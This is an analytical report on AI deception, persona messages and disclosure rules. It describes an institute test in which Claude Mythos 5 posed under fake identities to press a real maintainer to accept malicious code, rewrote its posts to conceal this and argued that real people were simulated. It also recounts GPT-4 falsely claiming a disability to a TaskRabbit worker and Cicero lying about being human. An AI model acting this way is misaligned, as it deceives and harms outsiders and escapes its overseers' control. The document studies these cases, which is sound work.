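The moderators complained to the university. Its ethics commission replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher but could not block publication. It added that the project gave important insights, that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators had helped with other studies, and they pointed out that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without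 experimenting on people who had not consented.

The university soon said that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly, including by coordinating with online communities beforehand. It also disclosed that the committee had advised the team in advance to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Because the paper was withheld, the best-known field experiment on AI personas exists only as a draft, without the full analysis that might have answered Willison.

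A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested a better way to get consent, borrowing from the ethicist Sissela Bok. Researchers whose study depends on secrecy can still ask people in advance whether they would accept that type of secret. The forum could have voted on whether to allow some deceptive research posts in the coming year, without learning which posts they were. The commenter suspected that the forum would have voted no.

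### The fake accounts in the AI Security Institute's test

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 wrote to real people under made-up names after reaching a false conclusion about its audience. It reached that conclusion by itself, unlike the model in Zurich, which people had told something false about its audience.

UK AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools. It reports that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. It also researched the project's maintainers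 and messaged other people directly.

When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. This concealment alone does not settle whether it knew it was deceiving real people, because a player who believes that everyone in a game is simulated may also hide what he has done.

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought the instruction necessary. In some runs, a prompt error also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, though the model sometimes misbehaved even with the right instructions. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, partly because the maintainer was alert and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in a secure environment.

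#### What the model took the maintainer to be

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the incident for the institute, found that this word and similar ones also appeared in the model's summaries of its own work. The summaries thus described real people as fictional, the opposite of the error in the AI Village, where o3's summaries presented things it had made up as facts.

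The investigators removed those words before the replay in which they gave Mythos 5 up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Facts about the recipient had not stopped any attacks. When the investigators also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though even three is troubling after such a clear instruction.

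The investigators also asked the model why it thought the maintainer was simulated, and collected 15 types of reason that they judged invalid. In some answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the person blocking it must be part of the exercise. In about a sixth, it argued that a responsible designer would never direct anyone at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a real outsider.

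Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They note that all the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and one would expect a wrong answer to need more bad arguments than a right one. Their comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though it had found no evidence for this.

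Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description is more accurate than "role-play gone wrong", because the maintainer was not taking part in a fiction with the model.

#### How common it is

To test whether this was an isolated result, the investigators built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The newer Anthropic models almost never did.

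Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs, over three times as often as it tried to deliver the code. This earlier stage of the attack matters more for in-character messages. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in most runs, so it might have gone further with more. According to their reasoning, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 usually gave up on an attack because of a practical obstacle. The newer models' reasoning was mostly that attacking an outsider was harmful or out of bounds.

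The improvement in Anthropic's newer models may be smaller than it seems. They often recognized that the exercise was a test of their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not do so when it writes to a real stranger. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 percent of its own internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Although the rate is low, a busy agent sends many messages and could still make the mistake repeatedly.

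The investigators do not claim that their results apply outside security exercises. But an agent that promotes a hotel may have a booking target, and it could similarly tend to believe whatever helps it meet that target.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Models were telling strangers false things about themselves before they could act for long without help. In early 2023, OpenAI described a safety test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and a researcher helped it hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed that a vision impairment made the images hard for it to see.

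The model has long been obsolete, and a person was operating the website for it, so the case is weak evidence of what agents do now. It is still a clear example of a message whose recipient did not know it was fiction. The worker asked a sincere question, and the reply claimed a disability that the model had invented. In June 2026, AISI introduced RealityTest, a benchmark for this situation that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

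### Cicero and a game that permits bluffing

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises of support are not binding, and betraying an ally is an ordinary way to win. In 2022 Meta published results for Cicero, an AI system that played 40 games against 82 people in an online league and scored more than twice the human average. Meta had tried to make Cicero largely honest with its allies, but Cicero sometimes promised them support and then attacked them.

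A Diplomacy player who is lied to has little to complain about. Everyone who joins a game knows from the rules, before the first message, that allies may lie about their moves, and has accepted the same freedom. The Reddit users lacked this protection.

The players had agreed to bluffing, but they had at most a general notice that they might be facing an AI. The website told its users that it had taken part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players. It did not tell these players that their own games included an AI, and Meta revealed Cicero's identity only after the research had ended.

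One exchange falls between the two. In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero went offline for ten minutes. When an opponent asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A human player might tell the same fib to explain a slow reply, and some opponents would count it as part of the game. But the rules invite lies about armies and alliances, not about being human, and the imaginary girlfriend helped maintain the belief that Cicero was human.

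### What an agent can check before it sends

Suppose the owner of the Vantry asks an agent to find people discussing holidays in the town and reply as a guest who stayed in March. The agent finds a woman on a travel forum asking where to take her daughter. Before posting, it can check who she is, what she has been told and whether she has agreed to any of this.

These checks matter when a message contains an invented speaker or experience that the reader might rely on. An agent that confirms a booking or moves an appointment has no character to explain, so it can skip them.

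#### Who the recipient is

The woman's account may be years old, with questions about other towns and replies from other users, which would be good evidence that she is real. If the account is new and empty, the agent knows less but should still treat her as real. Doing so wastes a little effort if she is simulated, but that is a smaller mistake than deceiving a real traveller.

Mythos 5's arguments show which evidence to disregard. The agent can't conclude that the woman is simulated just because its task would be easier if she were, or because its instructions don't mention her. An operator who wants to test the agent can give it a list of test accounts, and the agent can then treat everyone else as a member of the public.

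#### What the recipient has been told

The woman can't read the agent's instructions, so only what appears on her screen counts, including the message, the name on the account, any label and the forum's rules. If the rules ban promotion or AI-written posts, she has some reason to assume that she isn't reading either. If the account is named "Vantry Hotel AI assistant", she can see that the writer is an AI working for the hotel, but a story about sleeping there in March would still be false.

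The TaskRabbit worker's question is the simplest version of this check. A recipient who asks whether she is talking to a person has shown that she doesn't know, so the agent can no longer assume she understands that it is playing a character. An in-character answer would deceive her about what she asked.

#### Whether the recipient agreed

An agent sending in-character messages to real people should look for evidence that the recipients themselves consented, such as an account in a game that permits bluffing, a reply accepting a role-play or a record of joining a study. The user's claim that "everyone has consented" is weaker evidence, because the user benefits if the agent believes it. The agent can ask what people consented to and where. A dishonest user could lie again, as the Zurich team might have, but would have to invent a consent procedure that the agent could compare with the forum's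 rules.

Agreement also covers only what a person agreed to. A Diplomacy player has agreed to a game in which others may make false promises about Burgundy, and a volunteer who donates her posting history has agreed to let researchers read it, but neither has agreed to receive messages from an invented rape survivor.

#### Acting on the answer

If any of the checks fails, the agent can drop the character. It could tell the woman that it is an AI assistant for the Vantry and that the hotel has rooms overlooking the harbour. It could also return the draft to the owner and explain why it won't post it. He may then post the message himself, but he will have to do so knowingly and from his own account.

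However, most models in the replay answered correctly when asked and still attacked, so knowing the answer is not enough. One remedy would be to ask the question separately from the task and have software hold the message until it gets an acceptable answer. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would catch some messages that the agent would otherwise send.

It would miss others, because with few clarifications Mythos 5 more often than not failed to recognise, even when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Mythos 5 might therefore have approved its own messages to the maintainer. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For an agent that sends messages, that could mean a fixed list of permitted recipients, which the model cannot extend even if it concludes that somebody is fictional.

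## Whether knowing that a text is fictional or AI-made protects the reader

If an agent checks what a stranger knows before writing to her in character, it assumes that the knowledge would protect her. The all-audience rule depends on the same assumption. Experiments support this assumption for some kinds of knowledge but not others.

The traveller reading about the Vantry could know that the review comes from a novel, that a language model wrote it, or that the hotel's owner posted it to win her booking. Each can be true without the others. A novelist can write the review without AI, a model can tidy up a real guest's notes, and an owner can write the praise himself.

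### False facts in stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that contained claims about the real world, some of them false. A character in such a story might mention that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. On a general knowledge test a short time later, people used both the correct and the false claims from the stories as answers. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. The readers knew they were drawing on the stories. But reading them also made people more likely to think they had already known the answers, including errors that people rarely gave without having read the story.

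Marsh and Fazio (2006) found in *Learning errors from fiction* that students relied on errors in stories just as much when they were warned that the stories contained errors. Making the stories easier, which should have left readers more attention for checking, made no difference either. Readers did better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but according to a summary by Dreyer (2013), about 5 percent of the errors they caught still turned up in their test answers.

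Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, found that only the older children repeated the stories' errors, even though they were better than the younger ones at remembering the source of a fact. This is evidence against the idea that people repeat such errors simply because they forget where they heard them.

The effect extends beyond capitals and dates. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) had 28 students read a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters chat about 16 everyday topics. Each student read true claims on half the topics and false ones on the rest, such as that brushing your teeth doesn't prevent gum disease. Other students had picked the true version 92 percent of the time, so most readers should have known the right answers. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles,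 the readers judged whether statements on these topics were true "in everyday life". They made twice as many mistakes on topics where the story had made false claims as on those where it had made true ones.

Rapp and colleagues explain this through memory. Someone who reads that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky forms a new link between the two names, and when later asked about Kentucky, can recall that link before the older, correct one. Correcting the sentence while reading brings Frankfort to mind at the same moment. When the researchers asked readers to make such corrections, mistakes fell substantially, but few people read novels that way.

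Even stories of 125 to 150 words, not much longer than the hotel review, had the same effect in an online study by Salovich, Imundo and Rapp (2022), *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world*. False claims also left readers less sure of their correct answers and more sure of their wrong ones.

This doesn't mean that readers believed the kidnapping had happened. Fiction contains many true facts about real places, and people have good reason to learn from them, but they can learn false ones the same way. Someone who reads the Vantry review in a novel is unlikely to think that a real guest wrote it, but a year later she may remember that the hotel serves breakfast until eleven. Even readers who understood the satirist's joke may also remember the unemployment rate of 2.3 percent as fact.

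The evidence on opinions is less settled. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio, television and film. Stories shifted attitudes by about 0.28 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and researchers often call a shift of 0.2 small.) The effects were about as large when measured later. But these stories were broadcast or filmed rather than written, and many were meant to change minds. The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?* reports that an earlier review found that true stories had a significant effect on beliefs and fictional ones did not. That result concerns a story's message, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on stray facts.

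### Labels that say an AI wrote the text

Early studies of AI persuasion mostly measured how persuasive the models were. In 2024 Anthropic ran a study with 3,832 participants, who rated a claim before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. The 56 claims were on less familiar issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration. People wrote some of the arguments, and Claude models wrote the rest under four prompts, one of which allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources.

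In Anthropic's study, the prompt that asked the model to invent evidence produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Because the researchers had requested the inventions, these were performative falsehoods between them and the model, but a reader had no obvious way to tell them from real evidence. Anthropic did not test whether telling readers would have weakened the effect. Its best model at the time was about as persuasive as the human writers, who were not experts. Models have since improved, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

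In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages arguing for four of Anthropic's claims, including one on paying college athletes. In July 2024 they showed the messages to 1,601 Americans. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing. Support for the claims rose by an average of almost 10 points out of 100. It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a gap that could easily be chance, and there was practically no difference between the AI label and no label. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Yet 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

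Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several in which an AI label made people think less of a message or its source. But that doesn't necessarily make the message less persuasive. In one of these studies, readers rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. A label may even make people more receptive. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

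All this concerns arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them. A hotel review is testimony, so a label saying that no guest wrote it would remove most of the reason to believe it. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding messages than for the evidence-based ones they used, so their result doesn't show that a label on the Vantry review would do nothing. But "AI-written" is the wrong label for that review, because it would also fit an honest guest's notes that an AI had tidied.

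### Statements of persuasive intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report the clearest test of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and the server running it received no information about who had seen which disclosure.

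People who got no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. This group moved 6.3 points, argued back more, and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

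The AI label failed partly because people knew they were talking to an AI without it. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew, and almost 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. So the experiment shows little about accounts that pass for human, such as the ones on Reddit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't say which part of the longer disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot is instructed to conceal its purpose may put people off more than learning the purpose.

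A much vaguer warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people before a conversation that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in their views by 48 percent. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The warning described what language models in general may do, so it did not depend on anyone disclosing how a particular model had been prompted.

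With either disclosure, about half of the effect remained. Some of that may be reasonable, since people who know an argument is one-sided can still find it good. Both experiments measured views straight after one conversation, but people may soon ignore a warning that appears above every chat window, as they do cookie notices.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion that people were not told about. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and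 one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the corresponding shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point figure on its own is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

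Velez and colleagues did not design their study to test disclosure, which would have meant giving people the same conversation and telling only some of them what it was for. People who didn't know the purpose appear to have been safer, but the two groups differed most in how much persuasion they got. Forty percent of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. When it did come up, the chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier.

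People in the covert group also had some idea of what was happening. Like everyone in the study, they had agreed to take part and knew they might encounter persuasive material, and they were slightly more likely than others to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

A shorter experiment, which Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform before the main study, comes closer to a fair comparison. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect in the main study, but this had faded to almost nothing nine weeks after the instructions ended. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when the conversation is already about the subject of the persuasion. A fake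 review meets that condition because the traveller was looking for reviews of the Vantry.

### Three harms, and which of them recognition prevents

Knowing what a text is only partly protects a reader from the most obvious harm, which is ending up with a false belief. Knowing that a story is fiction should stop her from believing its events, but not from picking up its errors about the world. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument barely changes its effect, while knowing that someone wants to persuade her cuts the effect by about half. Knowing that no guest wrote a hotel review should remove nearly all of the review's effect, though the experiments on labels used arguments and did not test this.

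A false belief can also harm someone other than the reader. If the Vantry's review misleads too many travellers, it will harm the guesthouse across the harbour, whose owner can do nothing to stop them from believing it.

Another harm a reader can suffer is having no fair chance to judge the source. A traveller would normally allow for the fact that a hotel's owner wants her money, but she can't when he writes a review in a guest's voice. Drawing on philosophical work, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attribute the wrong of covert influence to its concealed purpose. On this view, the owner wrongs the traveller even if she reads his review and books elsewhere.

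Knowing what a text is protects a reader from unfair treatment, provided she learns the right fact before she relies on the text. The people whose opinions moved 6 points even after they saw the chatbot's instructions were treated fairly, whether or not they ended up with the right opinion. Those who saw only the AI label were not, because they learned that they were talking to an AI but not what its purpose was. A later explanation, like the one Meta gave Cicero's opponents, lets people reconsider but comes too late for decisions they have already made.

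The remaining harm is a loss of trust in a shared channel, such as hotel reviews, letters to the editor or a debating forum. Spotting fakes does not prevent this loss and may add to it. Once the traveller has spotted one fake review, she has reason to doubt the next, which may come from an honest guest. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people in the covert group said they trusted the chatbot as much as the others did, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

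Disclosure need not damage trust in this way. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning halved the persuasive effect without significantly reducing people's trust in generative AI. However, *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* describes how warnings on only some messages can lead people to assume that the others are accurate. A booking site that labelled half of its invented reviews could therefore make the other half more convincing.

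The novelist's readers lose no trust in reviews, because her fake review never appears among real ones. The teacher's pupils may become more suspicious of reviews, but that is the purpose of the lesson. Both fakes stay where people know what they are, which protects reviews as a source of information.

### How a disclosure travels with a text

A disclosure helps only if it reaches the reader, and a traveller who reads an AI-written review may be several steps removed from the conversation that produced it. The disclosure can take the form of words in the text, data attached to the file, or a pattern in the word choice.

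#### Words in the text

The model could write "This review is fictional" above the eighty-word review. Anyone who copies the whole text also copies the line, and the traveller can read it without special software. But someone could copy only the review, or delete the line to deceive readers. A summary or paraphrase can also drop it, as o3's compressed notes did in the AI Village.

An invented hotel name is a more durable safeguard than a separate disclaimer, because a photograph of the page, a clipped paragraph or even a loose paraphrase will still refer to no real business. It protects well against accidental deception, but not against a hotel owner who replaces it with his own hotel's name.

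#### Metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file but separate from its visible text, such as the author's name or the program that made the file. A model's software could attach metadata stating that the review is AI-written and fictional, and add a digital signature so that any change to the metadata would be detectable.

The traveller benefits only if every program that handles the file preserves the record and the booking site reads it and shows it to her. The record is usually lost at the first copy, when the owner pastes the review into the site's form, because pasting transfers only the text. Photographing or retyping the review also loses the record. The signature can reveal that a record was changed, but not that a missing record ever existed.

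#### Statistical watermarks

A statistical watermark hides a signal in a text's wording. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. The reader doesn't notice, but anyone with the key can redo the split at each word and count the green ones.

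About half the words in ordinary text are green, so an unmarked 80-word review would have around 40. Suppose the watermarked one has 60. Only about one unmarked review in 230,000 would have that many by chance, so a site that found 60 could be fairly confident that the review was watermarked.

This signal survives copying, pasting and retyping, which strip out metadata but leave the words the same. For this reason, Gallegos and colleagues mention watermarking as a possible way to keep AI text traceable. Editing weakens the signal, because each changed word loses its own bias towards green and also changes the split for the word after it. If the owner's edits leave only 40 of the 80 choices intact, the expected count falls to about 50. Roughly one unmarked review in 60 would reach that count by chance, so a site that used it as the threshold would wrongly flag more than 10,000 of a million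 honest reviews. If he asks another model to paraphrase the text, or translates it into French, the count drops back to around 40 and the signal is lost.

Short texts, including most reviews, are the hardest to watermark because they contain few words to count. Watermarking also needs the developer's cooperation, and the owner can avoid it by using a model that adds no watermark and runs on his own computer.

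Even an intact watermark shows only that a particular model probably produced a text, not why someone wanted it. In the experiments, people became harder to persuade when they learned a text's purpose, but someone has to state that purpose before it can be disclosed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such statements depend on what the chatbot's operators choose to report, so they want them to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could hold a political campaign to its statement, but in the Vantry's case would first have to discover that the owner had posed as the guest who praised the breakfast.

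## Should the exemption require every affected audience to recognise the frame?

A disclosure can be lost whenever somebody copies a text, so a developer also has to decide when a model may write a falsehood at all. The all-audience rule is one answer, and there are at least four others. All five permit a novel that every reader knows is a novel, but they differ on many other texts.

### Five rules

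Each rule completes the sentence "A performative falsehood is exempt from the rule against deception if...":

- *User rule:* the user recognises the frame.
- *All-audience rule:* every person in every affected audience recognises the frame, even if nobody could have predicted that the text would reach them.
- *Foreseeable-audience rule:* the ordinary members of every audience that the model has reason to expect recognise the frame.
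- *Harm rule:* the expected harm to people who take the text as sincere is below a set limit.
- *Split rule:* if the model sends the text, every recipient recognises the frame. If the model only drafts it, the user recognises the frame, and nothing in the conversation indicates that the text will mislead people at somebody's serious expense.

OpenAI excuses the satirist's made-up statistics on the grounds that the user doesn't expect them to be true, which amounts to the user rule. Under any of the five rules, a falsehood that isn't exempt breaks the honesty rule, and an exempt one may still break another rule, such as a ban on helping with fraud.

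### Adding up the harm

The harm rule needs a number. For each audience, an evaluator multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

expected harm = sum over audiences of (people reached × share who miss the frame × harm per person misled)

All the figures in this table are invented, to show how the sum works.

| Text | People reached | Share who miss the frame | Harm per person misled | Total |
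|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted review | 2,000 | 100% | $5.00 | $10,000 |
| Satire | 50,000 | 2% | $0.10 | $100 |
| Novel | 10,000 | 0.1% | $0.10 | $1 |

The satire misleads 1,000 people and the novel ten, so the all-audience rule rejects both, as well as the review. A harm limit of $1,000, also an invented figure, would stop only the review.

The total loss also grows with popularity. If five million people read the satire, its total would be $10,000, the same as the review's, though the satire would be no more deceptive. Dividing by the number of readers corrects for this, giving an average loss of $5 for the review and a fifth of a cent for the satire. But an average can hide large losses to a few people. A scam email that reaches 100,000 people and costs ten of them $1,000 each has an average loss of ten cents, far less than the review's. An evaluator would need to look at the total, the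 average and the worst individual loss.

Real figures would be hard to get. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems and considered one based on the damage a falsehood does. They thought it would be difficult and expensive to apply, because somebody has to trace events well beyond the statement. It can also miss people whom a falsehood harms indirectly, or who never find out that it was false. A traveller who sleeps badly at the Vantry may never learn that no guest had praised the bed. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer to judge an AI system's statements rather than their consequences.

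A sum of monetary costs leaves out people who were wronged without losing money, such as a traveller who believes a fake review but books elsewhere, or a Reddit user who argued in good faith with an invented trauma counsellor. An evaluator could put a price on being deceived, but no market sets one, so the figure would only reflect how much the evaluator already thought the deception mattered.

### A surprise party

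A woman planning a surprise party for her brother asks a model to write a message inviting him to a quiet dinner for two. Thirty people will be waiting at the restaurant. He is the message's only audience, and the surprise fails if he recognises the frame.

The user and harm rules exempt the message, but the all-audience and foreseeable-audience rules do not, because the recipient certainly won't know what it is. The split rule allows the model to draft the message but does not allow an agent to send it.

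Few people would think the sister had wronged him. Zvi Mowshowitz's own code of honesty allows a falsehood that a good joke needs, provided that it is harmless and the truth comes out within a few minutes at most. An invitation sent on Monday for a surprise party on Saturday would exceed his time limit. But the same two conditions, with a longer limit, would explain why most people don't mind surprise parties.

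She may not need the falsehood. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok asks anyone tempted to lie to look first for a truthful alternative, according to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. "Keep Saturday evening free, I'm taking you to dinner" would get the brother to the restaurant without the model stating anything false, though it would still mislead him by leaving out the thirty guests.

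If he then asks his sister's AI assistant what is happening on Saturday, it can decline to answer. Evans and colleagues recommend this for private information, provided the assistant always declines such questions. Otherwise he would learn from the refusal that something was going on.

### A phishing drill

A company asks an agent to email its staff a fake notice about an undelivered parcel, so it can see who clicks the link. The security manager has approved the drill, but the staff haven't, and the company would learn nothing if they knew which email was fake.

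Evans and colleagues distinguish fiction from falsehoods that work only if the audience doesn't recognise them. Readers can enjoy a story after being told it is made up, so a caveat is enough for fiction, but it would ruin the parcel email. For these falsehoods, they suggest tightly controlled exceptions, such as letting the police use an untruthful AI system undercover if a court has ordered it. They also suggest requiring "meta-truthfulness", which means that an AI system must be truthful about the broad circumstances in which it may say false things.

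A company can meet that requirement by telling people when they join that it sends fake scam emails several times a year. An employee who opens the parcel email still doesn't know that it is insincere, so on a strict reading she doesn't recognise the frame. On that reading, neither do the pupils who sort real reviews from invented ones, or a Diplomacy player whose ally is lying to him, so rules that require recognition would forbid the lesson and the game. It is more sensible to count notice as recognition if it reached the person beforehand and described the kind of falsehood to expect. Notice is not quite agreement, though, because an employee who dislikes the drills would have to find another job to avoid them, while a Diplomacy player can stay out of the game.

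The manager's approval can't replace the notice. He can't consent for other people, and a scammer can claim to be a security manager, just as the Zurich researchers claimed that Reddit's users had consented. An operator can make the manager's claim checkable by restricting the agent to addresses at the company's domain and to staff who have signed the notice.

The harm rule would probably exempt the drill, because it only takes a few minutes of people's time and causes some embarrassment. The rule doesn't count any real fraud the drill prevents. Counting benefits would fix that, but it would also help everyone else who lies for what they consider a good cause.

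### A speech with an invented nurse

A minister asks a model for a speech defending the hospital budget, reads it, agrees with it and delivers it. By delivering it she makes its claims her own, as the hotel owner did when he signed his op-ed. The same would be true if her press officer read it out on her behalf. A literal reading of the all-audience rule would wrongly reject the speech, because her listeners don't know that a model wrote it as one-sided argument on request. But nothing false remains for the exemption to cover. Before applying any of the rules, an evaluator should therefore check what is still false when a text reaches its audience.

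Suppose the speech also includes a nurse who thanked the minister in tears, and the minister knows that the model made her up. The user rule exempts the nurse. The harm rule probably does too, since no listener loses money by believing in her. The all-audience and foreseeable-audience rules do not. Whether the split rule exempts her depends on whether a false impression of the country's hospitals counts as a serious harm to voters.

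If the model added the nurse without telling the minister, it misled the minister along with everyone else. Without a shared frame, the falsehood isn't performative, and none of the five rules can excuse it.

### The actress in *Innocence of Muslims*

In July 2011 Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for *Desert Warrior*, an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. She earned $500 for a small part that required her to look concerned and say two sentences, one of them about a daughter who was only a child. The film's writer, Mark Basseley Youssef, had a different film in mind, which became *Innocence of Muslims*, an attack on Islam. Garcia appears in it for five seconds, with another voice dubbed over hers asking whether Mohammed was a child molester.

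Youssef put a trailer on YouTube in 2012. After somebody translated it into Arabic, it caused outrage across the Middle East, and an Egyptian cleric called for everyone who had helped make it, including the actors, to be killed. Garcia received death threats and moved house.

She asked the courts to make Google, which owns YouTube, take the film down. In *Garcia v. Google, Inc* (2014), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed, reasoning that she probably held a copyright in her performance. By acting in the film she had given Youssef broad permission to use her performance, and the judges would not have helped her if he had only changed the title, got the history wrong or edited her scene badly. But he had lied to get her to take part, and had used the scene "in a way she never could have foreseen".

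Eleven judges of the same court reconsidered that ruling and cancelled the order in May 2015, in an opinion reproduced in Open Casebook's *Part II*. They accepted that Youssef had tricked her but found that the law did not clearly give her a copyright in five seconds of acting. They did not rule on her other claims, and said she might have sought an order against other parties or on other grounds, such as defamation.

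Public Citizen, a consumer group, explained in a 2014 brief why she relied on copyright. American law protects websites from being sued over content that others provide, so she could sue Youssef, but not Google, for fraud or libel. A model that wrote the replacement line would be in a different position from both Youssef, who deceived her, and Google, which hosted the result, because it would have supplied some of the content.

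Suppose Youssef had asked a model for that line. He knows the film is scripted, so the user rule exempts the line. Viewers also knew they were watching actors, so in one sense they recognised the frame too, but they were mistaken about whether Garcia had spoken those words or agreed to be in such a film. Any rule that depends on recognition has to specify what people must recognise. The all-audience rule exempts the line if viewers only need to know that they are watching a film, but not if they must also know that Garcia never said it.

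What the model could foresee depends on the request. A model asked only for a line of film dialogue could not foresee that the line would be dubbed over an actress who thinks she is in another film, but it could if the request described her situation and asked for words to fit her lip movements.

The harm sum fails here because it counts only harm to people who were misled. Garcia says millions of people watched the trailer, but hardly any of them lost anything by thinking she had said the line, so the total is close to zero. The harm fell on Garcia, whom the film had not misled because she knew what she had said. The sum has to include harm that people who were misled cause to others. It would then also count the harm to the guesthouse across the harbour from the Vantry.

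Bok discusses a recruiter who creates the same problem. The recruiter invents a rumour that a candidate takes credit for other people's work, to see how a referee reacts. She lies to the referee, but the candidate, who never hears the rumour, may miss a promotion because of it.

### Why the reader's knowledge should count

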